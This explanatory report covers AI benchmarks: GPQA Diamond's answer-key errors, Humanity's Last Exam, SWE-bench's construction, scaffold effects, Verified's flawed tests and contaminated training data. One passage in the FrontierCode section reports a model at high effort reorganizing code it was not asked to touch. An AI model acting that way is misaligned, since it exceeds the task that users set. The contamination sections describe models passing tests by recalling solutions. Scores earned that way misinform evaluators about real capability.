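Many published Diamond scores come from the model developers. Epoch AI checked eight of them, one per developer, against its own runs. For GPT-5, for instance, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gap in a developer's favor was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

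The comparison rules out gross inflation for these models, but it could easily miss inflation of a few points. Epoch AI's standard errors of two to three points are too large for this comparison, because they largely reflect the choice of questions, which is the same for both scores. For GPT-5, the test would have flagged only a gap of more than 4.3 points. Seven of the eight published scores came from the models' developers, and the eighth, for a Mistral model, came from another evaluator. Six of the developers' seven scores were higher than Epoch AI's. The average difference was about one point, which could be due to chance.

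Choosing one model per developer also left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic had reported a score ten points higher than Epoch AI measured. Vals AI measured 59%, which falls between the two.

### How many items are sound

How far an honest score can rise above 96% depends on how many items have a correct answer key. The GPQA paper estimates from the specialists' agreement rate that between 74% and 100% of Diamond items have an objectively correct answer, and guesses that the true figure is near the top of that range. Recent scores support that guess, because if a quarter of the keys were wrong, a model that reasoned correctly would lose most of those items and could not reach 95% unless it had memorized the key or could predict the writers' mistakes.

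Later checks suggest that a few percent of the questions are unreliable. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts reviewed all 198 items and marked seven as unreliable because they disagreed with the question's author. For several of these, an original checker had also had doubts. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) manually checks three suspicious items. One probably has the wrong answer key, one is ambiguous, and one lists the same wrong option twice.

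Statistical searches for wrong answer keys are harder to interpret. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags 6 of 165 Diamond items on which weak models answer almost at random while strong models converge on the same wrong option. The study treats the keys as correct, but a wrong key and a very good distractor would both produce this pattern, so only a specialist can tell which it is.

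If the seven unreliable items are the only bad ones, a perfect model would be certain to get 191 of the 198 right, or 96.5%, and might gain another point or so by luck. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. Vaguely worded items can still have a guessable answer, so the ceiling could be slightly higher, but a better model has very little left to gain.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In January 2025, when the first reasoning models already scored above 70% on Diamond, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote its 2,500 questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. The questions cover over 100 subjects, including the humanities, and like GPQA's, they should not be answerable with a quick web search. About a quarter are multiple choice, and most of the others require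 a short exact answer.

GPQA tested its questions on people outside the field, whereas Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) first tested its questions on leading AI models and sent human reviewers only the ones the models got wrong. HLE's screening is close to the adversarial filtering behind HellaSwag, applied to whole questions instead of endings.

Keeping only the questions that models fail can raise the share with wrong answer keys, because a model also "fails" when it is right and the key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models miss all of those but only 20% of the sound ones. Among the questions that pass the filter, the share with a wrong key is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20), or 21%. Reviewers then have to find these errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only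 a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. The headline figure comes from the research organization FutureHouse, which compared the answers with published literature and counted misleading ones as well as wrong ones. The exam's makers partly confirmed the finding and promised continuing revisions.

The best model in the paper that introduced the test scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The two figures are not quite comparable, since Claude had tools, but most of the rise must be real. Claude's score also suggests that the 29% error rate in chemistry and biology does not hold for the whole test, because if 29% of all the answers were wrong, a model that was always right would score only about 71%.

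The ambitions for HLE shrank as scores rose. The first abstract presented it as the "final" academic benchmark of its kind. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, uses "expert-level" instead.

HLE-Diamond, a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, came out on September 22, 2026. Artificial Analysis describes it as half reasoning questions and half knowledge questions, and 272 of the questions include images. The even split is a sensible answer to the long argument about what GPQA measures, because evaluators can report the two halves separately. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes HLE-Diamond in the current index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2% on it and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 72.2%. An eight-point gap on 1,000 questions is far too large to be chance, so the test still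 separates the leading models, but a score of 80% leaves little room for improvement.

### Is the recipe obsolete?

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 5, 2026) treats GPQA as representative of a classic recipe for making tests. The tasks are text-only, they take an expert a few hours at most, a program can grade the answers, and human experts do better than AI. Epoch AI argues that any new test that is hard for the best models must lack at least one of these four properties.

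- Text only. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and had models find the step in the manual that first uses each part. The top models scored around 40%, and people seem to manage it in well under half an hour.
- Short tasks. Candidates include long runs of a strategic card game, in which a player has to improve from one game to the next, and software projects that would take people weeks or more.
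- Easy grading. Testers can borrow judges who already exist. Official judges graded AI solutions at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by the same criteria as the human ones, and law reviews or scientific conferences could do something similar.
- Human superiority. A test can use problems that nobody has solved, if a program can check a solution, or tasks such as making software run faster, where the human record is just one point on the scale.

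Epoch AI concedes that all of these take more time and money. Without easy grading, a score from one year's conference would also be hard to compare with the next year's, because human judges disagree and change over the years. There are few problems that nobody has solved, and a test made of them may give little more than a list of successes.

The case for the old method is that GPQA stayed useful for a long time. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, points out that GPQA predates current reasoning models and remained useful after they arrived. By Burnham's estimate, models saturated it only in the winter of 2025, two years after its release, while o1 immediately saturated some supposedly hard mathematics tests. Burnham credits the effort of having several experts review and try each question. The $120,000 spent on GPQA was a low price for two years of informative scores. The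 test can also still rank weaker models, since scores on the Vals AI leaderboard range from 27% to 95%.

Diamond scores rose in many steps over two years, as models improved at science questions in general. Models took longer to reach 95% on HellaSwag, almost four years, but most of that rise came in the first two months.

Burnham's praise and Epoch AI's obituary are consistent, because GPQA's questions could be carefully checked and still become easy for models. They were hard only while specialists knew and could work out things that models could not. HLE is the best evidence that this advantage has mostly gone, at least for short questions with checkable answers. Its makers had far more contributors and screened every question against the leading models, but the top score still rose from 8% to 74% in under two years. Anyone repeating GPQA's procedure today would need questions that specialists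 can answer and models cannot, and the best model now misses about seven of the 198 that Rein and colleagues selected in 2023.

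## SWE-bench and difficulty drawn from real software work

GPQA consists of hard questions that specialists were paid to write. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago instead built SWE-bench from problems that programmers had already reported and solved on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. To resolve a user's issue, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code. If the project's maintainers accept the changes, they merge them.

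### Turning GitHub history into tasks

Jimenez and colleagues chose 12 popular open-source projects written in Python and filtered their history in four steps.

1. They collected the projects' pull requests, 93,139 in all.
2. They kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, if it resolved an issue (its text contained a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and if it changed the project's test files. A programmer who edits the tests has probably added a check that the problem is gone. This left 11,407 candidates.
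3. For each candidate, they restored the code to its state just before the change and installed it.
4. They added the programmer's new tests and ran them twice, without the fix and then with it. They kept the candidate only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. This left 2,294 tasks.

The fourth step gives every task an answer key that nobody had to write for the benchmark. The researchers also dropped candidates whose tests called a function introduced by the fix, because a model could not guess the function's name from the issue. This check missed at least one case, described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

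| Project | Pull requests | After step 2 | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django (websites) | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy (algebra) | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| Matplotlib (charts) | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 |
| Nine others | 47,752 | 5,573 | 874 |
| Total | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

Only about one pull request in 41 became a SWE-bench task, and those that did are not a random sample of programming work. Django and Matplotlib had almost the same number of pull requests, but Django produced more than four times as many tasks, probably because its contributors more often linked their changes to an issue and added tests.

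The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code. Human fixes change 32.8 lines on average, but a few very large ones raise that figure. The typical fix changes about 15 lines in a single function.

### One task from issue to verdict

OpenAI later published a SymPy task as an example of a sound one. SymPy's kernS function turns text into a formula. In the issue, a user shows that kernS crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" with an error about a variable named kern, which the code had tried to use before giving it a value.

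The model receives this issue and the entire SymPy codebase from before the fix. It has to find kernS, work out how the program can reach the faulty line without setting the variable, and change the code so this can't happen. It submits a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add.

The tester then takes a fresh copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. One new test calls kernS on the user's text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x−1). Other tests in the same file already passed before the fix, and they would fail if the patch stopped the crash but broke how kernS handles other formulas. The typical SWE-bench task has one test that must start passing and 51 that must keep passing. A test that does not run counts as failed.

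A task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, shows how a nearly correct answer can fail. According to the issue, Sphinx formatted a heading wrongly when users turned on a certain setting. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had fine-tuned for this kind of work, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The edit failed a hidden test that turned the setting off. On a multiple-choice question about which function to change, SWE-Llama could have chosen correctly.

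### What the first models could not do

HellaSwag and GPQA put everything the model needs to see into a short prompt. In SWE-bench, the model first has to find the relevant code among thousands of files. Few models in 2023 could read more than a small part of a project at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a search program that picked files by matching words in the issue. In almost half of the tasks, the program missed every file that the human fix had changed when it had room for 27,000 tokens of code.

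Giving the models more code did not help. Claude 2, Anthropic's leading model at the time, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when given up to 13,000 tokens of code and 1.22% when given up to 50,000, although the larger amount more often included the right files. The researchers concluded that models had trouble locating the faulty lines among irrelevant code. But this was only part of the difficulty, since Claude 2 still resolved only 4.8% of the tasks when given exactly the files that the human programmer had edited.

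A model may also have to coordinate several changes, since the human fixes edit an average of three functions. Claude 2's patches rarely touched a second file and averaged 19.6 lines, including the surrounding context, while the human patches for the same tasks averaged 44.1.

Programmers also check their work by running the code, reading the errors and trying again, but the models in the first evaluations had one attempt and could not run anything. Only 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied to the code, so more than half of its attempts failed before any test could run.

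Claude 2 had the best result in the original paper, resolving 1.96% of the issues, while ChatGPT-3.5 resolved 0.17%. The scores were low partly because the models were weak and partly because they had to work without tools that any programmer would use.

### What a scaffold adds

Some of the same researchers supplied those tools a few months later in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which runs the model in a loop. At each turn the model writes a short thought and a command, the scaffold runs the command on the real code, and the model receives the result before choosing its next command. It can search the project, open and edit files, run the tests and correct its own mistakes.

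The scaffold also limits what the model sees. Its file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, and a search returns at most 50 results. If an edit would leave the code with invalid syntax, the scaffold rejects it and reports the error. It also shortens all but the last five outputs to one line each, so that old output takes up less of the model's context.

On the full benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 1.31% with the word-matching search to 12.47% with SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Lite, the 300-task subset, it resolved 2.7% of tasks with the search alone, 11.0% with an ordinary command line, and 18.0% with SWE-agent. More than half of that gain therefore came from letting the model act and see the results, and the rest from designing the commands to suit it.

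That design can easily go wrong. The score fell from 18.0% to 10.3% without the special editing command, and to 12.0% when the search summary was replaced with a tool that showed one match at a time, as programmers' editors do. With that tool, GPT-4 Turbo tended to look at every match until it ran out of budget or space in its context window. On 300 tasks, a gap has to be about six points to be statistically significant, so these two drops are just large enough, and the smaller effects in the study might be due to chance.

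The scaffold also changed which model came first. With the search program, Claude 3 Opus scored 3.8% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.3%. With SWE-agent, which the researchers had developed using GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo led with 12.5% to Claude 3 Opus's 10.5%. Both differences are too large to explain by sampling error. A SWE-bench score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together, and a ranking under one scaffold may not hold under another.

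Later models show the same effect. The table combines results on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version, from Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, last updated on September 1, 2026.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless) |
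| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% (standard) | 70.2% (custom) |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% (Factory) | 82.6% (mini-SWE-agent) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.8% (Claude Code) | 88.6% (mini-SWE-agent) |

The largest gap, for DeepSeek R1, is the least reliable evidence, because Epoch AI measured the lower score and DeepSeek reported the higher one. Part of the gap may come from models failing to use Epoch AI's tools correctly, which Brand and Denain observed in some of their runs. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model. It also finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

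The last two rows fit that finding. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, yet it did better than commercial coding products with many more features. The difference is statistically significant for GPT-5.5 but could be chance for Claude Opus 4.8. The products may have done worse because they stopped sooner. GPT-5.5 spent less than two minutes on a task with OpenAI's Codex, scoring 76.4%, and about seven minutes with mini-SWE-agent. But Factory's agent also took nearly seven minutes and scored no better than Codex.

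Testers who want to compare models usually give them all the same simple scaffold. SWE-bench's official site uses mini-SWE-agent for its default view of Verified, and Vals AI uses it for nearly all its runs. Measuring the most that AI can do requires the best scaffold for each model, but Epoch AI warns that a scaffold tailored to one model may end up tuned to the benchmark.

Even one tester's scores may not be comparable over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a February 2026 upgrade to its scaffold, test environment and token limits raised scores significantly, and its main chart now leaves out the older results. Some testers also skip tasks that won't run on their machines. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that its omissions barely matter, changing GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard by about 0.1 points.

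### How OpenAI and the authors made Verified

By August 2024 the best agents resolved 20% of the full SWE-bench. OpenAI was using the benchmark to judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, and its staff had found tasks that seemed impossible. This was a safety problem because such tasks could make the models look less capable than they were.

One SWE-bench task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user notices that a function ignores one of its settings and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" The hidden test requires the function to display a warning with exact wording, including the version in which the developers would remove the setting. The developers settled on that wording in a discussion the model cannot see, so a model could make the setting work perfectly and still fail the test.

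OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks randomly chosen from the original 2,294. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the fix. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another serious problem.

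The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both problems. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. To reach 500, it kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and chose among the rest at random.

The rule was deliberately strict. If each of the three reviewers wrongly flagged 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, the rule would remove 27% of the sound tasks. But a flaw that each reviewer had a 50% chance of noticing would get past all three only one time in eight. Flaws that most programmers would overlook could still survive, and OpenAI's 2026 audit found many.

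With the same scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. OpenAI took this as a sign that SWE-bench had underestimated models' abilities. Verified is also easier because it has fewer long tasks: only 9% are estimated to take an engineer more than an hour, compared with about 22% of the original. But scores also rose among tasks with similar time estimates, most clearly among the short ones, so the shift towards quick fixes can't fully explain the increase.

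The two scores also give a rough idea of what OpenAI discarded. If all the discarded tasks had been impossible, removing them would have raised GPT-4o's score from 16% to about 50%. Its score rose only to 33.2%, which implies that it had been solving around 8% of the discarded tasks. So some of them were solvable, and Verified probably left out difficult but fair tasks along with the broken ones.

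### From 33% to 97%

Developers soon made Verified a standard part of model announcements. The scores below come from different scaffolds, so small differences between rows mean little.

| When | Model | Score on Verified |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| By June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.2% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

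In late 2025, Anthropic reported a record 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, and listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 76.3%, or 77.9% for the Codex-Max version. Claude's 4.7-point lead over Gemini was just under the five points needed for statistical significance when comparing separate scores. When Vals AI ran both models with mini-SWE-agent, each scored 76.4%. Anthropic's set-up may therefore have contributed as much to the record as its model did.

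In February 2026, OpenAI noted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It stopped reporting Verified scores after an audit found flawed tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. In April, Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, wrote on Hacker News that Anthropic had saturated the benchmark at 93.9%, but that models with lower scores still had room to improve.

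Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives 96.0%, averaged over five runs. The 97.0% comes from Vals AI, which has since archived the test as saturated. On its leaderboard, DeepSeek V4 Pro is second at 96.4% and the fifth model scores 95.4%. The 1.6-point gap between first and fifth amounts to eight tasks, which is too few to be statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index for these scores is about 0.92, which falls in their "very high" category.

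Vals AI also divides its results by the reviewers' time estimates. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 88% of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 75% of those estimated at 15 minutes to an hour, and 40% of the 42 estimated at one to four hours. For Claude Opus 5, the figures are 98%, 97% and 90%. The resolution rate rose most for the one-to-four-hour tasks, but that group is so small that more than half of the newly resolved tasks came from the middle group. Only three tasks are estimated to take longer than four hours, so Verified barely tests performance on long projects.

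### How much of software work the test covers

SWE-bench is much more realistic than HumanEval, whose short, self-contained problems were the usual programming test in 2023. Real users reported the problems in SWE-bench, and project maintainers accepted the solutions. Brand and Denain, who reviewed SWE-bench Verified for Epoch AI, argue that saturating it would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own, but they also show that this is a small part of software work.

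All the tasks are in Python, though this seems to matter less than one might expect. Claude Opus 5 scored 89.5% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine programming languages. That is 6.5 points below its score on the Python tasks. The difference doesn't precisely measure the effect of language, because the tasks may also differ in difficulty, but a model that could only repair Python would have done far worse. Images are a more serious gap. The same model scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Multimodal, where issues include screenshots and design sketches.

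The choice of projects is narrow too. Django supplied 37% of the original tasks and supplies nearly half of Verified. The five largest projects account for more than 80% of Verified's tasks, and the five smallest for about 8%. If a model improved by ten points on Django alone, its total score would rise by almost five points. The projects are also some of the best-known in Python, so models have probably been trained on their code. A company's private code would be less familiar, and Brand and Denain expect similar tasks there to be harder.

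Jimenez and colleagues planned to keep SWE-bench current. Their filtering needs little human work, so they could keep adding tasks from pull requests newer than the models being tested. Adding tasks takes much more work when people check each one by hand, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, and that set has kept the same 500 tasks. Half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier, and one concerns the move from Python 2 to Python 3.

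Most of the tasks are small changes. The reviewers estimated that 39% would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. The fixes average 5 changed lines in the first group and 14 in the second. The time estimates may be too low. Engineers working for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four of the "under 15 minutes" issues. But four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and Brand and Denain note that nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the code. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% add features and 4% reorganize existing code.

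SWE-bench selects pull requests that close an issue and come with their own tests, and these are likely to be contained repairs. The reviewers then removed tasks with vague descriptions, which made the scores fairer but took out a normal part of the job. Engineers often have to find out what the person asking for a change wants, or design something for which no tests exist yet.

SWE-bench gives full marks to any patch that passes the tests, however badly written. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023, warning that generated code is often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code. The models they examined tended to solve the exact problem in the issue while ignoring the project's style and existing helper functions. Human programmers often improved the surrounding code too, to prevent related problems. The tests come only from the files that the human programmer changed,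 so a patch could break a distant part of the project and still pass. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers judged whether they would accept patches that had passed.

FrontierCode, a newer test from the AI company Cognition, grades code quality directly. Patches must pass hidden tests and also meet criteria written by the projects' maintainers, such as adding enough tests and avoiding certain kinds of solution. Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4% on its main set at medium reasoning effort. The tasks may also be harder in other ways, so the gap between this score and 96% does not measure quality alone. But Anthropic found that the score fell at the model's highest effort levels because it started reorganizing code it hadn't been asked to touch. A short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss. On SWE-bench, the same changes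 would not have lowered the score as long as the tests passed.

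## How flawed tests and leaked solutions undid SWE-bench

In early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was stuck near 81%. The remaining tasks could have been too hard for the models, or the tasks themselves could have been flawed. After an audit that February, OpenAI concluded that many of the tasks were flawed, stopped using the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

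OpenAI ran its reasoning model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks o3 did not reliably solve. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were so narrow that they accepted only one way of writing the fix. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram tool to show the type hints that programmers attach to variables. The developer who made the original fix wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests load that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that adds the feature correctly but gives its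 function another name fails before the tests check anything.

In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide because they also checked for features the issue did not request. In one task from the algebra project SymPy, the issue describes a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p but misses the solution x = 0. The pull request behind the task fixed this and two other reported problems, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem described in the issue but failed the tests for the other two. The last seven flawed tasks had miscellaneous problems.

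Three developers had checked each of these tasks in 2024. In *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a Latent Space interview published with the audit, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins explained that a flaw is much easier to find when reviewers can compare a strong agent's best attempt against the tests. The agents of 2024 were too weak to produce many such attempts.

### How high an honest score could go

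If no model can honestly pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest score a model can honestly earn, called the noise ceiling, is 83.6%, or 418 of the 500 tasks. The record of 80.9% was already within three points of that.

The estimate could be off in either direction. OpenAI audited only the tasks that o3 often failed, and the remaining 362 may include unfair ones that o3 happened to pass. Counting those would lower the ceiling. But a model can sometimes pass a flawed task, either by choosing the same function name as the original developer or by inferring it from the project's naming conventions.

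*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for overly strict tests in all 500 Verified tasks. Each model read the issue and its tests, and a task was flagged if both judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. Among tasks that earlier evidence had marked as unfair or fair, this method flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. In total, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. The 30 best public submissions resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

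A model that resolved every unflagged task and 31% of the flagged ones would score about 84%. This matches OpenAI's figure partly by luck, because the two calculations assume different shares of unfair tasks and different pass rates on them. A stronger model than those in the study would probably guess more of the unstated details and score higher.

Other estimates of the ceiling were higher. According to Latent Space, SWE-bench's original creators put it between 87% and 95%. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors, though it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0% in September 2026 also counts against a ceiling of 84%. The model failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI judged flawed. Either many of those tasks were fairer than the engineers thought, or the model had memorized the answers.

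Aggarwal and Hu also checked whether the rejected fixes were correct. They had Claude loosen the tests of the flagged tasks so that other reasonable fixes could pass, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behavior, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so for comparison they also made Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed there. The difference supports the flags, but it also suggests that some of the 61% are bad patches. If all of them were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 7 and 12 points, so Aggarwal and Hu treat those gains as upper limits.

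### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Weak tests, by contrast, raise scores. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write stricter tests for Verified. They looked for lines of code that the original tests never ran, and they generated plausible but wrong patches to see which ones those tests accepted. They then regraded 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

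One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell a wrong patch from an unfair test. A Django task requires a new way of passing a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The human fix converts the password to text first. The original tests try only text passwords, so 25 agent patches that skip this step passed. Yu and colleagues count those patches as wrong because they fail if the password is a number. But the issue, as the researchers summarize it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and OpenAI's engineers might have called the new test too wide. The researchers did have a model remove tests that depended on details of the human fix, so unfair new tests don't fully explain the one-in-five figure, but they probably account for some of it.

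Overly strict tests lowered the top submissions' scores by at most 7 to 12 points, and weak tests raised them by about 15 points on average. These errors partly cancel out in the total, so a score of 78% could be roughly right even though many individual patches were graded wrongly. But the errors can still change the ranking of close competitors, because they affect each agent differently. All 30 submissions changed rank under the stricter tests, and 28 of 30 did under the looser ones.

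### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had classed as nearly impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a new setting whose name does not appear in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a setting by that name and dated it to around Django 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions did not give too much away, and staff reviewed the strongest cases by hand. All three models reproduced material they could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly, Claude quoted word for word a programmer's comment in the affected code, and Gemini produced details of a task and its fix from the task's ID alone. These examples show that each developer's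 training data included some of the tasks or their solutions. But OpenAI selected the most striking cases and did not say for how many of the 500 tasks each model reproduced such material.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, give counts for other models. They revealed each issue to the models piece by piece, without the code, and human experts noted when a model produced specific details it had not yet been told. Every model did this on more than 65% of Verified tasks and recalled part of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

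The lower figure is a better measure of recall, because the 65% includes tasks on which the model only named the right file or function, and a model that knows Django well could often guess those. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Shanchao Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% on projects outside it. Much of the apparent recall may therefore be good guessing.

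To see how much familiarity raises scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the tasks by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, and reordering and rewriting code without changing what it did. Four models, most of them small and cheap, scored 6.0 to 14.4 points lower on the disguised version of Verified. The same changes did not lower scores on tasks created after the models' release, so the disguise itself does not seem to make tasks harder.

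However, disguising the tasks makes it harder for models to use two kinds of knowledge. A model may remember the fix to a particular bug, which is contamination in the strict sense, or it may be familiar with Django's code, as an experienced Django programmer would be. Most of the models' extra effort on disguised tasks went into finding the relevant code, which suggests that general familiarity explains much of the drop in performance. That familiarity is real and useful knowledge, but it would not help with a company's private code.

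*BenchChecker* (2026) removes the tasks it classes as contaminated. The scores of the ten leading Verified submissions then fall by up to 11.8% of their original value. On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar test in other programming languages, the drop reaches 55.9%, and it is larger for harder bugs. The remaining tasks could be harder for other reasons, so these figures probably don't measure the effect of contamination alone.

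Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's authors, rejects the charge. Press (2026) argues that models had not memorized the public answers, because they scored about 0% on SWE-bench at first. This is a fair point about 2023, when models failed nearly every task although most of the fixes had been on GitHub for years, but it is a weaker defense of scores in 2026. Early models often could not produce a patch that fitted the code, so a vague memory of the right fix would have helped them little. Since then, the benchmark's popularity has also led people to post many more copies and discussions of its tasks online.

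### Why the two faults compound

Remembering the fix gives a model little advantage on a sound task it could have solved anyway, but it can decide whether the model passes a task with an unstated requirement, such as a function name that other models have to guess. OpenAI found that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed, and it attributed this to their knowledge of such requirements.

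A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Two models are equally good at programming, and each resolves 95% of the 418 sound tasks. The first was not trained on any of the tasks and produces the missing detail by chance in 10% of the 82 flawed ones. The second was trained on them and reproduces the detail from memory in 60% of the flawed ones. The first model scores 81% and the second 89%, a gap due entirely to memorization.

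As scores approach the ceiling, the sound tasks stop separating the leading models, and the flawed tasks have more influence on the ranking. Mia Glaese, who leads several research teams at OpenAI, told Latent Space that the benchmark had begun to measure whether an agent could guess the name of a function. Watkins said the true ceiling was hard to estimate, but that models might already have reached it if one discounted the 31 tasks.

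### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, had designed it with both problems in mind. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, in three sets:

- 731 public tasks from 11 open-source projects;
- 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, which Scale AI keeps private so that it can check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public set;
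- 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that it bought from startups.

The open-source projects all have "copyleft" licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. But anyone can download the code, so the protection depends on companies' caution.

SWE-bench Pro rewrites each issue and adds a list of requirements to make grading fairer. Where the tests expect particular function names, it lists those too, which would have fixed the pylint task. It also excludes changes of only a few lines. The average human fix is 107 lines long and affects four files, compared with about 33 lines in the original SWE-bench.

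Scores on the private code were much lower. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startups' private tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% and 9.1%. The researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code, but contamination of the public set could explain part of it, and their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

In February, OpenAI questioned models about SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found only a few mild signs that they knew them. No model could reproduce a whole fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best result on the public set then went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure depends on the test set-up, since Deng and colleagues list 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* shows how much the scaffold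 can matter. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 37.4% with a plain command line and 52.1% with OpenAI's Codex. Even measured from 43.6%, the rise to 80.3% was very fast.

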